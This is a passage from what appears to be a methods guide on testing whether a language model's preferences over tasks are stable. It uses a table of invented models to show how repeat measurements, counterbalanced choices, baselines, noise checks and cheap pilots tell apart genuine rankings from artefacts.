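The five models in the table are invented, and each answers questions about the same pool of tasks, a quarter of which are harmful. The first results column comes from repeating the original questions with the options in the same order. The second gives the share of pairs for which the model picks the same task in both orders, answering once in each. The other three are correlations between a frozen rule's predictions and the measured scores of 240 unseen tasks, the last of which is a within-kind correlation. To pass, a result has to be clearly better than coin flips or shuffled tasks would give. In the last two columns, it also has to beat a rule based on length.

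| Model | Repeat measurement | Counterbalanced choices | Unseen tasks overall | Unseen tasks within a kind | New format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at random | 0.02, fail | 50%, fail | 0.03, fail | −0.04, fail | 0.01, fail |
| Answers by position | 1.00, pass | 0%, fail | All tied, fail | All tied, fail | All tied, fail |
| Only avoids harmful tasks | 0.90, pass | 69%, pass | 0.95, pass | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
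| Has a ranking in one format | 0.92, pass | 80%, pass | 0.87, pass | 0.45, pass | 0.04, fail |
| Has a stable ranking | 0.92, pass | 80%, pass | 0.87, pass | 0.45, pass | 0.40, pass |

The model that answers by position has the best repeat measurement in the table but the lowest agreement once the options are swapped, lower than that of random answers.

As in the two-group example, the model that only avoids harm has the highest overall score on unseen tasks. Its ranking has two levels, so it is easy to predict. A rule based only on whether a task is harmful would also score 0.95 for this model, and 0.83 for the stable one. Both models would clear a pass mark of 0.8, but the main rule beats this harmfulness baseline by 0.04 for the stable model and not at all for the harm-avoiding one. The within-kind column separates the two models much more clearly.

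The 69% for counterbalanced choices is misleading too. The model always chooses consistently on pairs with one harmful and one harmless task, which make up 37.5% of the total. On the other 62.5%, it chooses consistently half the time, the rate expected from random choices.

The last two models have identical results until they are tested on the new format, so a study that used only one format could not distinguish them, however many tasks it had.

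### From a pattern to a sentence

This table gives the strongest sentence that each pattern of results supports, and the test to run next.

| Pattern | Strongest sentence | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking doesn't repeat | "No stable ranking appeared with this number of answers." | Collect more answers per task, and compare duplicates to find the source of the noise |
| It repeats, but choices follow position | "The answers depended on option order and don't show which tasks the model favours." | Allow reasoning or reach the model through another program |
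| Choices survive counterbalancing, but the rule fails on unseen tasks | "The model ranks the listed tasks consistently." | Try the closest siblings, then develop another rule on the fitted tasks |
| The rule works overall but fails within kinds | "The model favours some kinds of task over others, including in new examples." | Remove harmful tasks and measure reliability within kinds |
| It works within kinds, but only on familiar topics | "The rule predicts single unseen tasks on topics it was fitted to." | Add topics to the fit and test on fresh ones |
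| It works within kinds but fails in a new format | "The rule predicts single unseen tasks in the original format." | Ask about the fitted tasks in the new format |
| It passes every check | "For this persona, the ranking extends to unseen tasks of these kinds in the formats tested." | Use tasks from another source, then measure behaviour outside the choice |
| Its score on unseen tasks is clearly above the noise ceiling | None yet | Look for leakage |

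For the model that only avoids harm, the sentence in the fourth row should be more specific: "The model avoids harmful tasks, including new ones."

A failure in the table means that the test could have detected a useful effect but didn't. If a researcher measures a within-kind correlation of 0.10 on 123 tasks, the 95% interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.27. This includes both zero and 0.25, the correlation the study was designed to detect, so the researcher would report the result as inconclusive and add tasks.

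A researcher who reports that a rule failed within kinds should calculate how much measurement noise could have weakened a true correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) did this after measuring which exam questions each model became better or worse at when irrelevant text came first. The patterns had almost no correlation between models, and noise alone could not explain this. On one benchmark, the measurements were reliable enough that a true correlation of 0.30 would still have shown up as at least 0.22.

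A bug in the code can also cause a failure. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes probes that predict which of two replies a person preferred. An earlier version of the code cut off the ends of long conversations, where the replies were. This made the two conversations identical in 7.7% of the held-out pairs, and the code scored all of those pairs as errors. Long tasks could lose their endings in the same way, so it is worth reading a sample of the prompts exactly as the model received them.

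The write-up should report the results of each check separately. A test in a new format should run in a separate conversation, as in the behavioural tests by Slama and colleagues. Otherwise, a model that has just stated a preference may act on it only to stay consistent with its earlier answer.

### Cheap checks that can end a study

Fully ranking 200 tasks with the method described earlier takes about 61,000 answers, and Ajayi and colleagues' ladder test took about 420,000 calls per model. A pilot with 400 answers can show whether either is worth running.

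The researcher draws 200 pairs from the fitted tasks, matching tasks of the same kind and using each task at most once. The model answers each pair once in each order. Because the pairs share no tasks, the simple formula for independent results applies. A model that chose by coin flip would agree with itself on 43% to 57% of pairs in 95% of pilots, while one that picks its favourite 80% of the time would agree with itself on 68%. The first three models in the table would all be easy to identify, with agreement near 0% for the position model and near 50% for the other two.

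The same answers show how often the model refuses and how often the parser fails. Thomas and colleagues retried each invalid answer once, dropped it if the retry also failed, and discarded a model if more than half of its answers were invalid.

Asking about the same 200 pairs in a second format takes another 400 answers. If the model's choices in the two formats agree only half the time, even though they agreed when the order of the tasks was swapped, the ranking is probably specific to one format. But the researcher should collect more answers per pair before stopping because of a result near 50%. A model that picks its preferred task only 70% of the time, with the same preferences in both formats, would make the same choice in both on only 58% of pairs, which is barely outside the range expected from coin flips.

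After the pilot, the researcher runs the checks that use the fewest resources first. The researcher fits the ranking twice and checks its reliability within each kind of task, then tests the rule against the baselines using only the fitted tasks. If the rule can't beat the baselines there, it is unlikely to do so on unseen tasks. The unseen tasks come last because the researcher can use them only once.
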